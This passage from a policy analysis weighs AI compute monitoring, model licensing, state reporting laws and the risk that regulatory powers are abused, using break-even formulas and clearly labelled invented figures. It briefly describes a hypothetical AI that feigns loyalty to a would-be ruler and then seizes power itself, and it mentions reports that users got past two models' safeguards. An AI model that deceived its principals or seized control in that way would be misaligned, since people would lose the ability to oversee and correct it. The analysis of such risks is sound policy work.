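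The controls may also reduce future coverage. In *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, experts said the restrictions hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips. The United States would find it much harder to track chips that no American company had designed or sold.

### A few large buyers, or everyone?

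The NSA's phone-records program covered nearly all Americans to find a few terrorists. Compute monitoring can be much narrower, because few organizations can afford thousands of advanced chips. The Commerce Department judged in 2024 that four large providers dominated the US cloud market. Monitoring them would cover most rented computing power without monitoring personal computers.

How narrow a program is depends on its details. The 2024 proposal would have required reports only on large training runs, but identity checks on every foreign customer, however small. The department refused to exempt small providers because attackers could use them instead. The November rule requires a license only above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, and it exempts the systems that online stores and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. But a data center may still have to ask many customers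 about their ownership to find the few the rule covers.

The break-even value of privacy depends heavily on the number of people affected. If the invented $500 million program targets a disaster that would otherwise happen once every 200 years, its benefit is $750 million a year, which leaves $250 million a year to cover the loss of privacy and liberty.

| Customers monitored | Break-even loss of privacy and liberty for each |
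|---|---|
| 50 | $5 million a year |
| 5,000 | $50,000 a year |
| 5 million | $50 a year |

Fifty large companies would probably accept the intrusion for far less than $5 million each, especially if the government kept their business plans secret. A program covering five million customers would affect students, small firms and hobbyists, and $50 each is less than the $60 a year that people in Winegar and Sunstein's survey would pay to keep their data private. If more efficient training lowers the threshold far enough, a program that began with a few large buyers could come to resemble the phone-records program.

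### Checking claims without seeing the work

The government can check how many chips a company is using without reading its code or data. Cloud providers' billing records already show who rented chips, how many, and for how long. Like phone records, they leave out the content, but they can still reveal a company's plans to a competitor. To limit this risk, a provider could report only whether a customer has crossed the threshold.

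Location checks can reveal even less. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This exchange reveals nothing about what the chip is computing. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but the hardware would probably need much more research.

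A developer could prove claims about training in a similar way. It would divide its training records into segments and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone edits the segment. The inspector would choose segments at random and check them on the developer's premises. If the developer had falsified 10% of the segments, checking 30 would give a 96% chance of finding at least one. If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be 26%. These checks improve detection but not coverage, since they can't reveal training on chips the developer never declared.

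People disagree about whether chip tracking is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

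The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems the chips run. An analyst should subtract that risk from the checks' benefit. If the checks led to one extra $10 billion cyberattack every 50 years (an invented figure), the expected loss would be $200 million a year, almost as much as the Budget Office's limit for the total compliance cost.

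Supporters reply that the bill limits what the government can demand. According to *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, the bill cannot be interpreted as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. This protects owners from a remote shutdown by officials or hackers, but it makes the response slower. An official who discovers a smuggled chip can investigate the seller or refuse the next license, but the chip keeps running in the meantime.

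## What would model licensing or developer reporting have to achieve?

Once officials know who has the chips to train a dangerous model, they still need a way to deal with the model itself. Licensing gives them the power to stop it, because a developer can't train or release a model without their permission. With reporting, they only learn what the developer has found and what it plans to do. Licensing can prevent harm directly, but it also delays safe models. Reporting costs far less, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on the information.

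### The cost of waiting

Staff and paperwork are usually a small part of what licensing costs. The larger part is the benefit people lose while they wait. Suppose developers want to release ten advanced models a year, a licensing agency holds each one back for a month, and each month's delay costs society $1 billion. (All these figures are invented.) Licensing then costs $10 billion a year. If it is meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, it must achieve:

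p × r = C / L = $10 billion / $1 trillion = 0.01

That is an absolute risk reduction of one percentage point a year, or one disaster prevented every 100 years. If the license removes 20% of the risk, it breaks even only if a disaster would otherwise happen every 20 years. The invented compute-monitoring program had to prevent one every 2,000 years, because it cost a twentieth as much.

To break even, a month's review of a model must lower the chance of disaster by one in a thousand. A model that is barely more capable than those already on sale may add less risk than that, so even a perfect review of it wouldn't be worth the cost. An agency could therefore review some models for a month and exempt others. Each week of review costs about $230 million per model here, and the first week of testing will probably find more than the fourth, so the agency could also consider what each extra week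 adds.

A month-long government review adds almost no delay to a model's release if the developer would have spent that month on its own tests anyway. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before a planned release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

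### Why revenue is a poor measure of the loss

A company's published sales are an unreliable estimate of the cost of a delay. Most customers keep using an older model while they wait, so the developer loses only part of the new model's sales. Customers also usually get more value from a model than they pay for, and sales figures leave out the difference. The table gives invented figures for one month and assumes that the old and new models cost the same to run.

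| | With the new model | With the old model | Loss from a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to customers | $4.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $1 billion |
| What customers pay | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| What customers gain after paying | $1.2 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion |

The delay costs society $1 billion, split equally between the developer and its customers. An analyst who used the new model's revenue would estimate the cost at $3 billion, and one who used the developer's lost revenue would estimate it at $0.5 billion. Neither figure includes effects on people who never buy the model, such as patients who would benefit from a drug it helps to discover or victims of criminals who would use it. If customers switch to a rival while they wait, the rival gains part of what the developer loses.

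In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because users had reportedly found a way past their safeguards. ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that the company had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, which also cut off Americans. If losing each model cost $1 billion a month, an invented figure, two weeks without both would cost about $1 billion. The order would break even if it lowered the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by ten percentage points, or of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 points.

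### Mistakes in both directions

Drug regulators have made this trade-off for decades. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

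McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed the analysis in a comment with the same title. The drop from 42 to 16 can't all be attributed to the law, since drug research might have slowed anyway. Economists later used British companies, which worked under different rules, as a comparison to separate the law's effect from other causes. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a cure.

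Supporters of the 1962 law also have a baseline problem. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept thalidomide off the US market under an older law, which already required evidence of safety. That success is a strong argument for some power to stop a dangerous product, but it can't be counted as a benefit of the 1962 law.

More recent evidence also shows that barriers to approval can be expensive. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that when the FDA made it easier to sell generic drugs after 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Consumers gained more from the change than was lost by weakening the incentive to invent new drugs. Mulligan also found very large net benefits from the fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

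An AI licensing agency would have to weigh the same two mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that refusing a license keeps a model off the market for a year and costs $12 billion, while a dangerous model would cause a $1 trillion disaster. If q is the chance that a model is dangerous, the agency should refuse the license when:

q × $1 trillion > (1 − q) × $12 billion

This is true when q is above about 1.2%. An agency that followed the rule would be wrong most of the time. If 50 models each had a 2% chance of being dangerous, it would refuse all 50 to stop one. If the possible harm were only $10 billion, the agency should refuse a license only when q is above 55%.

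Officials may not follow either rule. The public can see the victims of a bad drug, but not the people who die waiting for a good one, so a drug regulator has more reason to fear approving too much than too little. With AI, the pressure could favor approval. A developer refused a license is probably a rich company with millions of customers, and it can point to foreign rivals that face no such delay.

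### Fewer competitors

Licensing can also reduce competition, because application costs burden small companies more than large ones. Secret rules make this worse. The White House finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) explained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers had read the rules, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

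An analyst shouldn't count the whole of a price increase as a cost to society. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and weaker competition raises prices by 5% and reduces purchases by 4% (invented figures). Customers pay developers almost $5 billion more for the purchases they still make, which is a transfer. The net loss is the value, minus the cost of supply, that customers would have got from the purchases they no longer make. If prices were initially close to the cost of supply, this loss is about half of 5% × 4% × $100 billion, or $100 million a year.

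Slower improvement could cost much more than that. If customers valued each year's models at $150 billion, and having fewer competitors made those models worth 2% less, the loss would be $3 billion a year. That would raise the annual cost of the hypothetical licensing system from $10 billion to $13 billion. To break even, the system would then have to prevent one disaster every 77 years instead of one every 100.

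### Licensing proposals in 2026

No US federal law requires a license to train or release an AI model. The closest proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

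The bill gained some momentum after Democrats won the November midterm elections. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) described the bill as effectively a permit system for work on advanced AI, but thought it unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

The pause would be the most expensive part in the short run. At $1 billion a month for each model, holding back one year's ten models for twelve months would cost $120 billion. To break even, the pause would have to lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 12 percentage points in total.

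The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, stops short of licensing. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without joining a federal testing program and handing over its code, training data or model weights on request. Officials would test the system and report the risks they found, but the bill sets no standard that a model has to pass. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, or $30 million for a month. In the invented example, a month's delay cost the developer $500 million in sales, so whether the fine deterred such a developer would depend on how far above the minimum it was set.

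The program would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident," which includes a loss of control and attempts to deceive its operators. An analyst needs this kind of evidence to estimate p. The Energy Department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A contents list from Senator Blackburn's office shows that a broader draft bill has sections with nearly the same titles. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

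The two bills set the threshold for "advanced" AI differently. Hawley and Blumenthal's covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could approve a new definition. That fixed threshold will cover fewer of the dangerous systems as training becomes more efficient. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the head of the new department could adjust the threshold, which would keep it up to date but give one official wide discretion over who needs permission.

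Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar considered a narrower power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The talks had stalled by the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that a Republican objection had blocked a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner.

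A power to block only some models costs much less than requiring a license for all of them. If the government held back one model in ten for three months, the delay would cost $3 billion a year instead of $10 billion. But the government would have to pick the right one, and the developer knows more about the model than the government does.

Another bill would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model after release in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The shutdown power would cause no delay in a year without an emergency. But it would reduce the loss only if someone noticed the danger while a shutdown could still help, and it couldn't recall copies that outsiders had already downloaded.

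### What Europe's cost estimates left out

The European Union's AI Act mainly sets duties for systems in "high-risk" uses, such as law enforcement, border control and the courts. Developers of most of these systems check their own compliance, and most other AI systems need no official permission, so the Act is not a general license. The official estimates of its cost therefore cover documentation, testing and oversight, and are little help in estimating the cost of waiting for a license.

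Even these simpler costs caused a dispute. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) put them at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study by three consulting and research organizations, including the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), gave a much higher figure. According to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, compliance would add 17% to the cost of AI investment, which comes to about €29,000 for a €170,000 system.

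The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF (2021), used the 17% figure to argue that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It also predicted a 20% fall in AI investment, according to Tech Monitor. CEPS (2021) replied that the center had applied the figure to all AI investment, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems, and had counted things that companies would do without the law.

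The Commission expected about 10% of AI systems to be high-risk. Applying the 17% to a tenth of the investment reduces the cost from €30 billion to about €3 billion. But in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, doubted the 10% because the Act defined high risk so broadly. Voss asked Parliament to commission a new assessment. If the share were 30%, the cost would be about €9 billion.

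People also disagreed about the baseline. The center's analyst, Ben Mueller (not the John Mueller of the counterterrorism studies), told a reporter that the estimate included a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff answered, in an article that ITIF reproduced, that most AI companies already had one, so including it would be misleading. Both could be right about different companies, since a medical-device maker probably has such a system, while a start-up that sells hiring software may not. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, warned readers to treat the Commission's assessment and its supporting study as separate sources, because the Commission had left out some of the study's costs.

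The choice of cost estimate can determine whether the rules pass a break-even test. Suppose a badly designed high-risk system would cause €100,000 of harm over its life (an invented figure). If the rules cost €6,500 per system, they break even by preventing that harm in one system out of 15. If they cost €29,000, they must prevent it in more than one out of four.

The 2021 estimates are also out of date. European legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models before adopting the Act in 2024, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. An analyst using the estimates today would have to include the added duties and adjust the timing for the proposed postponement.

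### When does a report reduce risk?

A report about a dangerous model lowers the risk only if the developer files it, someone acts on it, and the action works. As with compute monitoring, r is the product of the three:

r = chance reported × chance acted on × chance the action works

Suppose a reporting system costs $50 million a year and is meant to prevent incidents that each cost $10 billion. Developers report 80% of the warning signs, someone acts on a quarter of the reports, and half of those actions work. (These figures are invented too.) Then r is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the break-even frequency is:

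p* = $50 million / ($10 billion × 0.1) = 0.05 a year, or one incident every 20 years

The table shows how the result changes with the first two chances. The third stays at one-half.

| Chance reported | Chance acted on | Risk reduction | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 10% | one incident every 20 years |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 12.5% | one every 25 years |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | one every 40 years |
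| 0.8 | 0.05 | 2% | one every 4 years |

Acting on half of the reports instead of a quarter helps more than perfect reporting. Legislators who want more from a reporting law may do better to pay for staff to read the reports than to require more reports. The FBI's 5,000 leads a day are an example of information arriving faster than anyone can sort it.

Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves decisions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause a $2 billion incident, and fixing it would cost $100 million. The expected loss without the fix is $200 million, so a developer with no report should pay for it. With an accurate report, the developer pays only if the flaw exists, which cuts the expected cost from $100 million to $10 million. The report is therefore worth $90 million because it avoids needless fixes, even though it prevents no additional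 harm.

If the chance of the flaw is only 1%, the expected loss is $20 million, and nobody would pay for the fix without more information. An accurate report lowers the expected cost to $1 million, so it is worth $19 million, nearly all of it from preventing incidents. In both cases, the report is worth nothing if it can't change what anyone does.

People other than officials can also act. A developer may fix a problem because it would be embarrassing to publish it, a customer may choose a safer model, and other developers may learn from an incident. An analyst should count these responses but not the precautions a developer would have taken anyway.

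### Reporting laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that together these laws amount to a national standard, since Congress is unlikely to act soon.

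| Law | In effect | Whistleblower provisions | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | Yearly, from 2028 |

Some of these differences affect how much developers report and how soon. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. A shorter deadline helps most when an incident is still spreading. Whistleblower rules help when a company wants to hide something. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer in Illinois must send monthly updates to employees who use the anonymous reporting channel and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors.

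Illinois also goes furthest in checking what developers disclose. A developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and must publish any important change to its safety framework within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also hire an independent auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification.

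The audit checks compliance with the law, so it can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company that follows a weak framework could still pass. Critics also doubted that there would be enough qualified auditors with clear standards. CNHI, a newspaper group, reported that a legislator named Curran saw nothing in the bill to stop a next-door neighbor from conducting the audit. Amendments then specified who could carry out an audit and what it should cover, but the industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

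Because developers already have to follow California's law and will soon have to follow New York's, an analyst should judge the Illinois audits by what they add. Suppose audits cost $20 million a year in total, raise the chance that a warning sign is reported from 80% to 90%, and raise the chance that someone acts on it from 25% to 30%. The risk reduction rises from 10% to 13.5%. Against $10 billion incidents, the audits break even if there would otherwise be one every 17 or 18 years:

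p* = $20 million / ($10 billion × 0.035) = 0.057 a year

All of those numbers are invented, but data from Illinois could replace some of them after 2028. Auditors' fees will show the cost, and the number of problems auditors find that developers had left out of their reports will help show the benefit. OpenAI endorsed the bill, which suggests it didn't expect the cost to be ruinous. It may also have expected smaller rivals to find the audits harder to afford once their revenue passed $500 million.

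None of the three laws makes a developer wait for permission to release a model, so they avoid most of the cost of delay. But an official who reads an alarming report may have to rely on other laws, public pressure or the company's own judgment to get the problem addressed.

### The 2024 federal proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a federal reporting rule in 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which would have covered developers of large models and owners of large computing clusters. They would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answered follow-up questions, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The thresholds were 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster.

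Asking companies about their plans matters because training can be quick. A cluster that just met the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at full capacity. If companies reported only finished work every quarter, officials might not hear about a model until months after its training ended.

The bureau estimated that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across about 15 companies, or about 333 hours per company (83 per quarter). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) thought quarterly reports too burdensome and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. It also warned that the bureau would have to review large amounts of information quickly.

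At an invented rate of $150 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $750,000 a year. If reporting removed 10% of the risk of $10 billion incidents, the rule would break even at one such incident every 1,300 years. If the true burden were twenty times as large, it would break even at one every 67 years. The industry's complaint about paperwork is therefore a weak argument against the rule. Its warning about the bureau's workload is a better one, because r is zero if nobody has time to read the reports. The proposal followed from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

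### Using reports to decide what to stop

Reporting can also lower the cost of a power to stop models. In the earlier example of ten models a year, if reviewing every model for a month lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, the benefit and the cost are both $10 billion, so the license only breaks even.

Now suppose the agency uses a $50 million reporting system to choose two models for review and lets the other eight go ahead. Delaying the two models costs $2 billion, so the total cost is $2.05 billion. If the reports are good enough that the two models account for 80% of the risk that review could remove, the benefit is $8 billion. If the reports are no better than choosing at random, the two models account for 20% of that risk on average. The benefit is then $2 billion, and the system fails the test by the $50 million spent on reporting.

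## How does the risk that a power is repurposed enter the calculation?

An agency that reads developers' reports and can hold back their models could also hold back a model because its developer had annoyed the president. This would be repurposing, which means using a power for a purpose other than the one legislators granted it for. The calculations so far leave out this risk. Adding it to the formula gives the highest probability of serious abuse at which a power is still worth having.

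### Adding abuse to the formula

Let q be the yearly chance that the power leads to serious abuse, and A the loss that such abuse would cause. The power is worth its cost only if:

p × L × r > C + q × A

Here C covers everything else the power costs, including delay and the everyday loss of privacy. The highest tolerable chance of abuse is:

q* = (p × L × r − C) / A

Suppose, using invented figures, that a power prevents $2 billion of harm a year and costs $1 billion a year, and that its abuse would lead to entrenched authoritarian rule, a loss of $5 trillion. The break-even probability of abuse, q*, is then the $1 billion net benefit divided by $5 trillion, or 0.02% a year (one in 5,000). If the loss were $1 trillion, q* would be 0.1%.

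Even $5 trillion may be too low. It works out to about $14,700 for each of 340 million Americans, or $490 a year if authoritarian rule lasted thirty years. Many people would pay more to keep free elections and independent courts. If each American valued them at $5,000 a year, the loss over thirty years would be $51 trillion, ignoring interest, and q* would fall to one in 51,000.

Most abuse is less severe. If officials misused the power once every five years to punish a company, at a cost of $500 million each time, the average cost would be $100 million a year. That would reduce the annual surplus from $1 billion to $900 million and lower the ceiling on the probability of the worst abuse from 0.02% to 0.018%.

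As with p and r, q should include only the risk that the new power adds, because a country can slide into authoritarian rule without it. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that any figure for the chance of a tiny group taking control of the United States "would be made up," but he wasn't confident that it was below 1%. A 1% chance spread evenly over twenty years (an invented period) would be 0.05% a year. A new power that raised this risk by two-fifths would reach the 0.02% ceiling.

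### Evidence from the Anthropic dispute

In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel traced the label to a 2018 defense bill meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for keeping steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War.

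It is disputed whether the Pentagon repurposed a power when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). But a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, finding "ample support," with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon also has a legitimate reason not to depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Dwarkesh accepted that as a reason to refuse to buy from Anthropic, but not as a reason to threaten Anthropic's business with other companies.

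The case still belongs in the analysis despite the court's ruling, because a statute can be broad enough to permit uses its drafters never intended, and those uses can do harm even when they are lawful.

The dispute is still weak evidence about the worst kind of abuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. An analyst can therefore split q into two parts:

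q = chance of an attempt × chance that correction fails

The Anthropic case is mainly evidence about the first part, since it suggests that officials will use old powers in new disputes. It provides little evidence about the second, because Anthropic got a hearing in court and stayed in business. If officials attempted serious abuse once every ten years, courts, legislators and voters would have to stop all but one attempt in 500 to keep the risk within the 0.02% ceiling.

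### When both sides name a catastrophe

Supporters of a power can point to human extinction, which at the value used earlier costs $4.4 quadrillion in American lives alone. Opponents can point to permanent tyranny, which the blogger thedavidsj argued in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* "could plausibly be worse than no future at all." Either side can make the calculation favor its position by counting a large enough loss and leaving out the other side's. Sunstein pointed out in 2002 that a government that took precautions against every risk could neither act nor refrain from acting.

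When both losses are vastly larger than C, the money cost hardly matters, and the power passes if:

(p × r) / q > A / L

The break-even point depends on the ratio of the two losses, so multiplying both by a thousand does not change it. Suppose a power lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in 100,000 (an invented figure). The table shows how much the power could raise the yearly chance of permanent tyranny and still break even.

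| How bad tyranny is compared with extinction | Highest tolerable increase in the chance of tyranny |
|---|---|
| A hundredth as bad | one in 1,000 |
| A tenth as bad | one in 10,000 |
| Half as bad | one in 50,000 |
| Equally bad | one in 100,000 |
| Twice as bad | one in 200,000 |

People who disagree about the ratio of the two losses may still agree about a power that greatly reduces one risk and barely affects the other. In closer cases, they need evidence for both probabilities, and an opponent's guess about the risk of tyranny deserves as much scrutiny as a supporter's guess about the risk of extinction.

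A human seizure of power could also lead to an AI takeover. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson described an AI system that pretends to be loyal to a person who wants to seize power. The system helps that person win, encourages the new ruler to deploy it in the military, and then seizes power itself. If 1% of human seizures of power ended in extinction (an invented share), A would rise by $44 trillion, and q* in the first example would fall from one in 5,000 to about one in 49,000.

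### The case for withholding powers

Dwarkesh recently argued against giving governments broad powers over AI. He said terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that writing them into law would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka." Officials could call a model manipulative because it told users that the president's tariffs were misguided, or a security threat because it refused to help with mass surveillance. Officials had already stretched the word "relevant" to justify the phone-records program.

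Dwarkesh also expects control over AI to become much more valuable, because AI systems will eventually do most of the work of soldiers, police and officials. At present a ruler needs people to carry out orders, and they can refuse, as East German border guards did when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Obedient AI systems would not refuse, and they would remove the shortage of staff that limits surveillance. Dwarkesh estimates that having AI check a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. If the price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling tenfold every year, the same surveillance would cost $300 million two years later. A power that looks safe when Congress grants it could therefore become more dangerous even if its wording stays the same.

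Other writers have described how a seizure of power might happen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies and bureaucracies could serve a foreign enemy, people at the companies that build them, or leaders already in office. Davidson argued that one person could do what used to take many conspirators, by secretly training AI systems to be loyal and waiting for the military to adopt them. Whoever controlled an automated army might never have to use it, since the threat would be enough.

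A more specific objection to compute controls is that they may require watching everyone who uses AI chips, which have countless legitimate uses. Uranium has only two main uses, so governments can control it without watching the people who use the electricity it generates. The blogger thedavidsj, who had advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect dangerous uses of chips without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. This is a serious problem for a worldwide system that decides what every chip may do, but a much weaker objection to checking where chips are or who rents thousands of them, and thedavidsj accepted some export controls and customer checks.

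The case for withholding a power must also account for the powers the government already has. Dwarkesh pointed out that it can already pressure AI companies through permits for power plants, antitrust cases and contracts with their suppliers, so a new power may add less to q than its opponents fear. But the government could use a new power more directly, and the risk also depends on the character of the government. In an essay republished by ArcaMax, Michael Gregory argued that under an authoritarian regime, safety rules become tools for making companies comply. A value of q estimated under one administration may therefore be far too low for the next.

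### The case for granting them

In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Vermeule drew a general defense of government power from the debates over the US Constitution. James Madison wrote that any power to promote the public good involves "a discretion which may be misapplied and abused." Vermeule concluded that the best level of abuse is above zero, because preventing all of it would mean giving up powers that do more good than harm. In the formula, a positive q × A is acceptable if the benefit exceeds it.

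Limits on government power that are meant to prevent tyranny can also lead to it. Opponents of the Constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime because a ruler might use one against the people. Alexander Hamilton replied that a country without an army would invite invasion, and that a foreign conqueror would destroy its liberty as surely as a despot at home.

The same reply applies to AI companies, since their leaders could also misuse powerful AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that licensing raises the yearly chance that officials seize power by 0.03 percentage points but lowers the chance that a company's leaders do so by 0.02 points. If the losses are equal, the net increase is 0.01 points, half of the 0.02% ceiling in the first example. An analyst who counted only the risk from officials would reject the power, because 0.03 points is above the ceiling.

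In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that US policy was falling behind the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes his claim that the most powerful systems might soon look less like cars and airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials," and accuses him of using fear to crush competitors. Amodei does have a commercial interest in the rules, but he asked for these powers only months after the Pentagon had used older ones against his own company, so he had good reason to know the danger that such powers will be repurposed.

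An argument about government control in general can't settle whether to grant a particular power. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson, complained that the Anthropic dispute had become an abstract quarrel over who should control AI, when how the government gets involved and on what terms matter more. Dwarkesh opposed broad regulation but accepted that some regulation is inevitable. He proposed bans on specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and laws against government misuse of AI. Bans like these give officials less discretion, so they should have a lower q. They may also have a lower r, because a ban on using a weapon does little to stop someone who is willing to break the law and needs to succeed only once.

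### Repurposing counted as a benefit

An analyst can easily count repurposing as a benefit when it should be a cost. In its 2003 request for comments on homeland security rules, OMB asked how agencies could include "auxiliary benefits not directly related to the homeland security purpose." It didn't ask about the risk that officials would misuse a rule, although the same document discussed "countervailing risks" in its request on health and environmental rules.

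Some auxiliary benefits are harmless, such as when an inspection for bombs in food shipments also finds spoiled meat, but others are what opponents fear. Suppose, using invented figures, that a compute-monitoring program costs $500 million a year and prevents $400 million of harm from dangerous AI, so it fails the break-even test. Tax investigators then start using its customer records and recover $150 million a year. If the analyst adds that sum to the benefits, the program passes by $50 million, but only because officials have used it for something else.

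Part of the mistake is counting recovered taxes as a gain to society, when they are mostly a transfer. OMB left transfers of federal money out of its totals. But the problem remains when the second use does real good, such as catching violent criminals. Each new group of officials with access adds another way for someone to misuse the data, so the new use raises q as well as the benefit.

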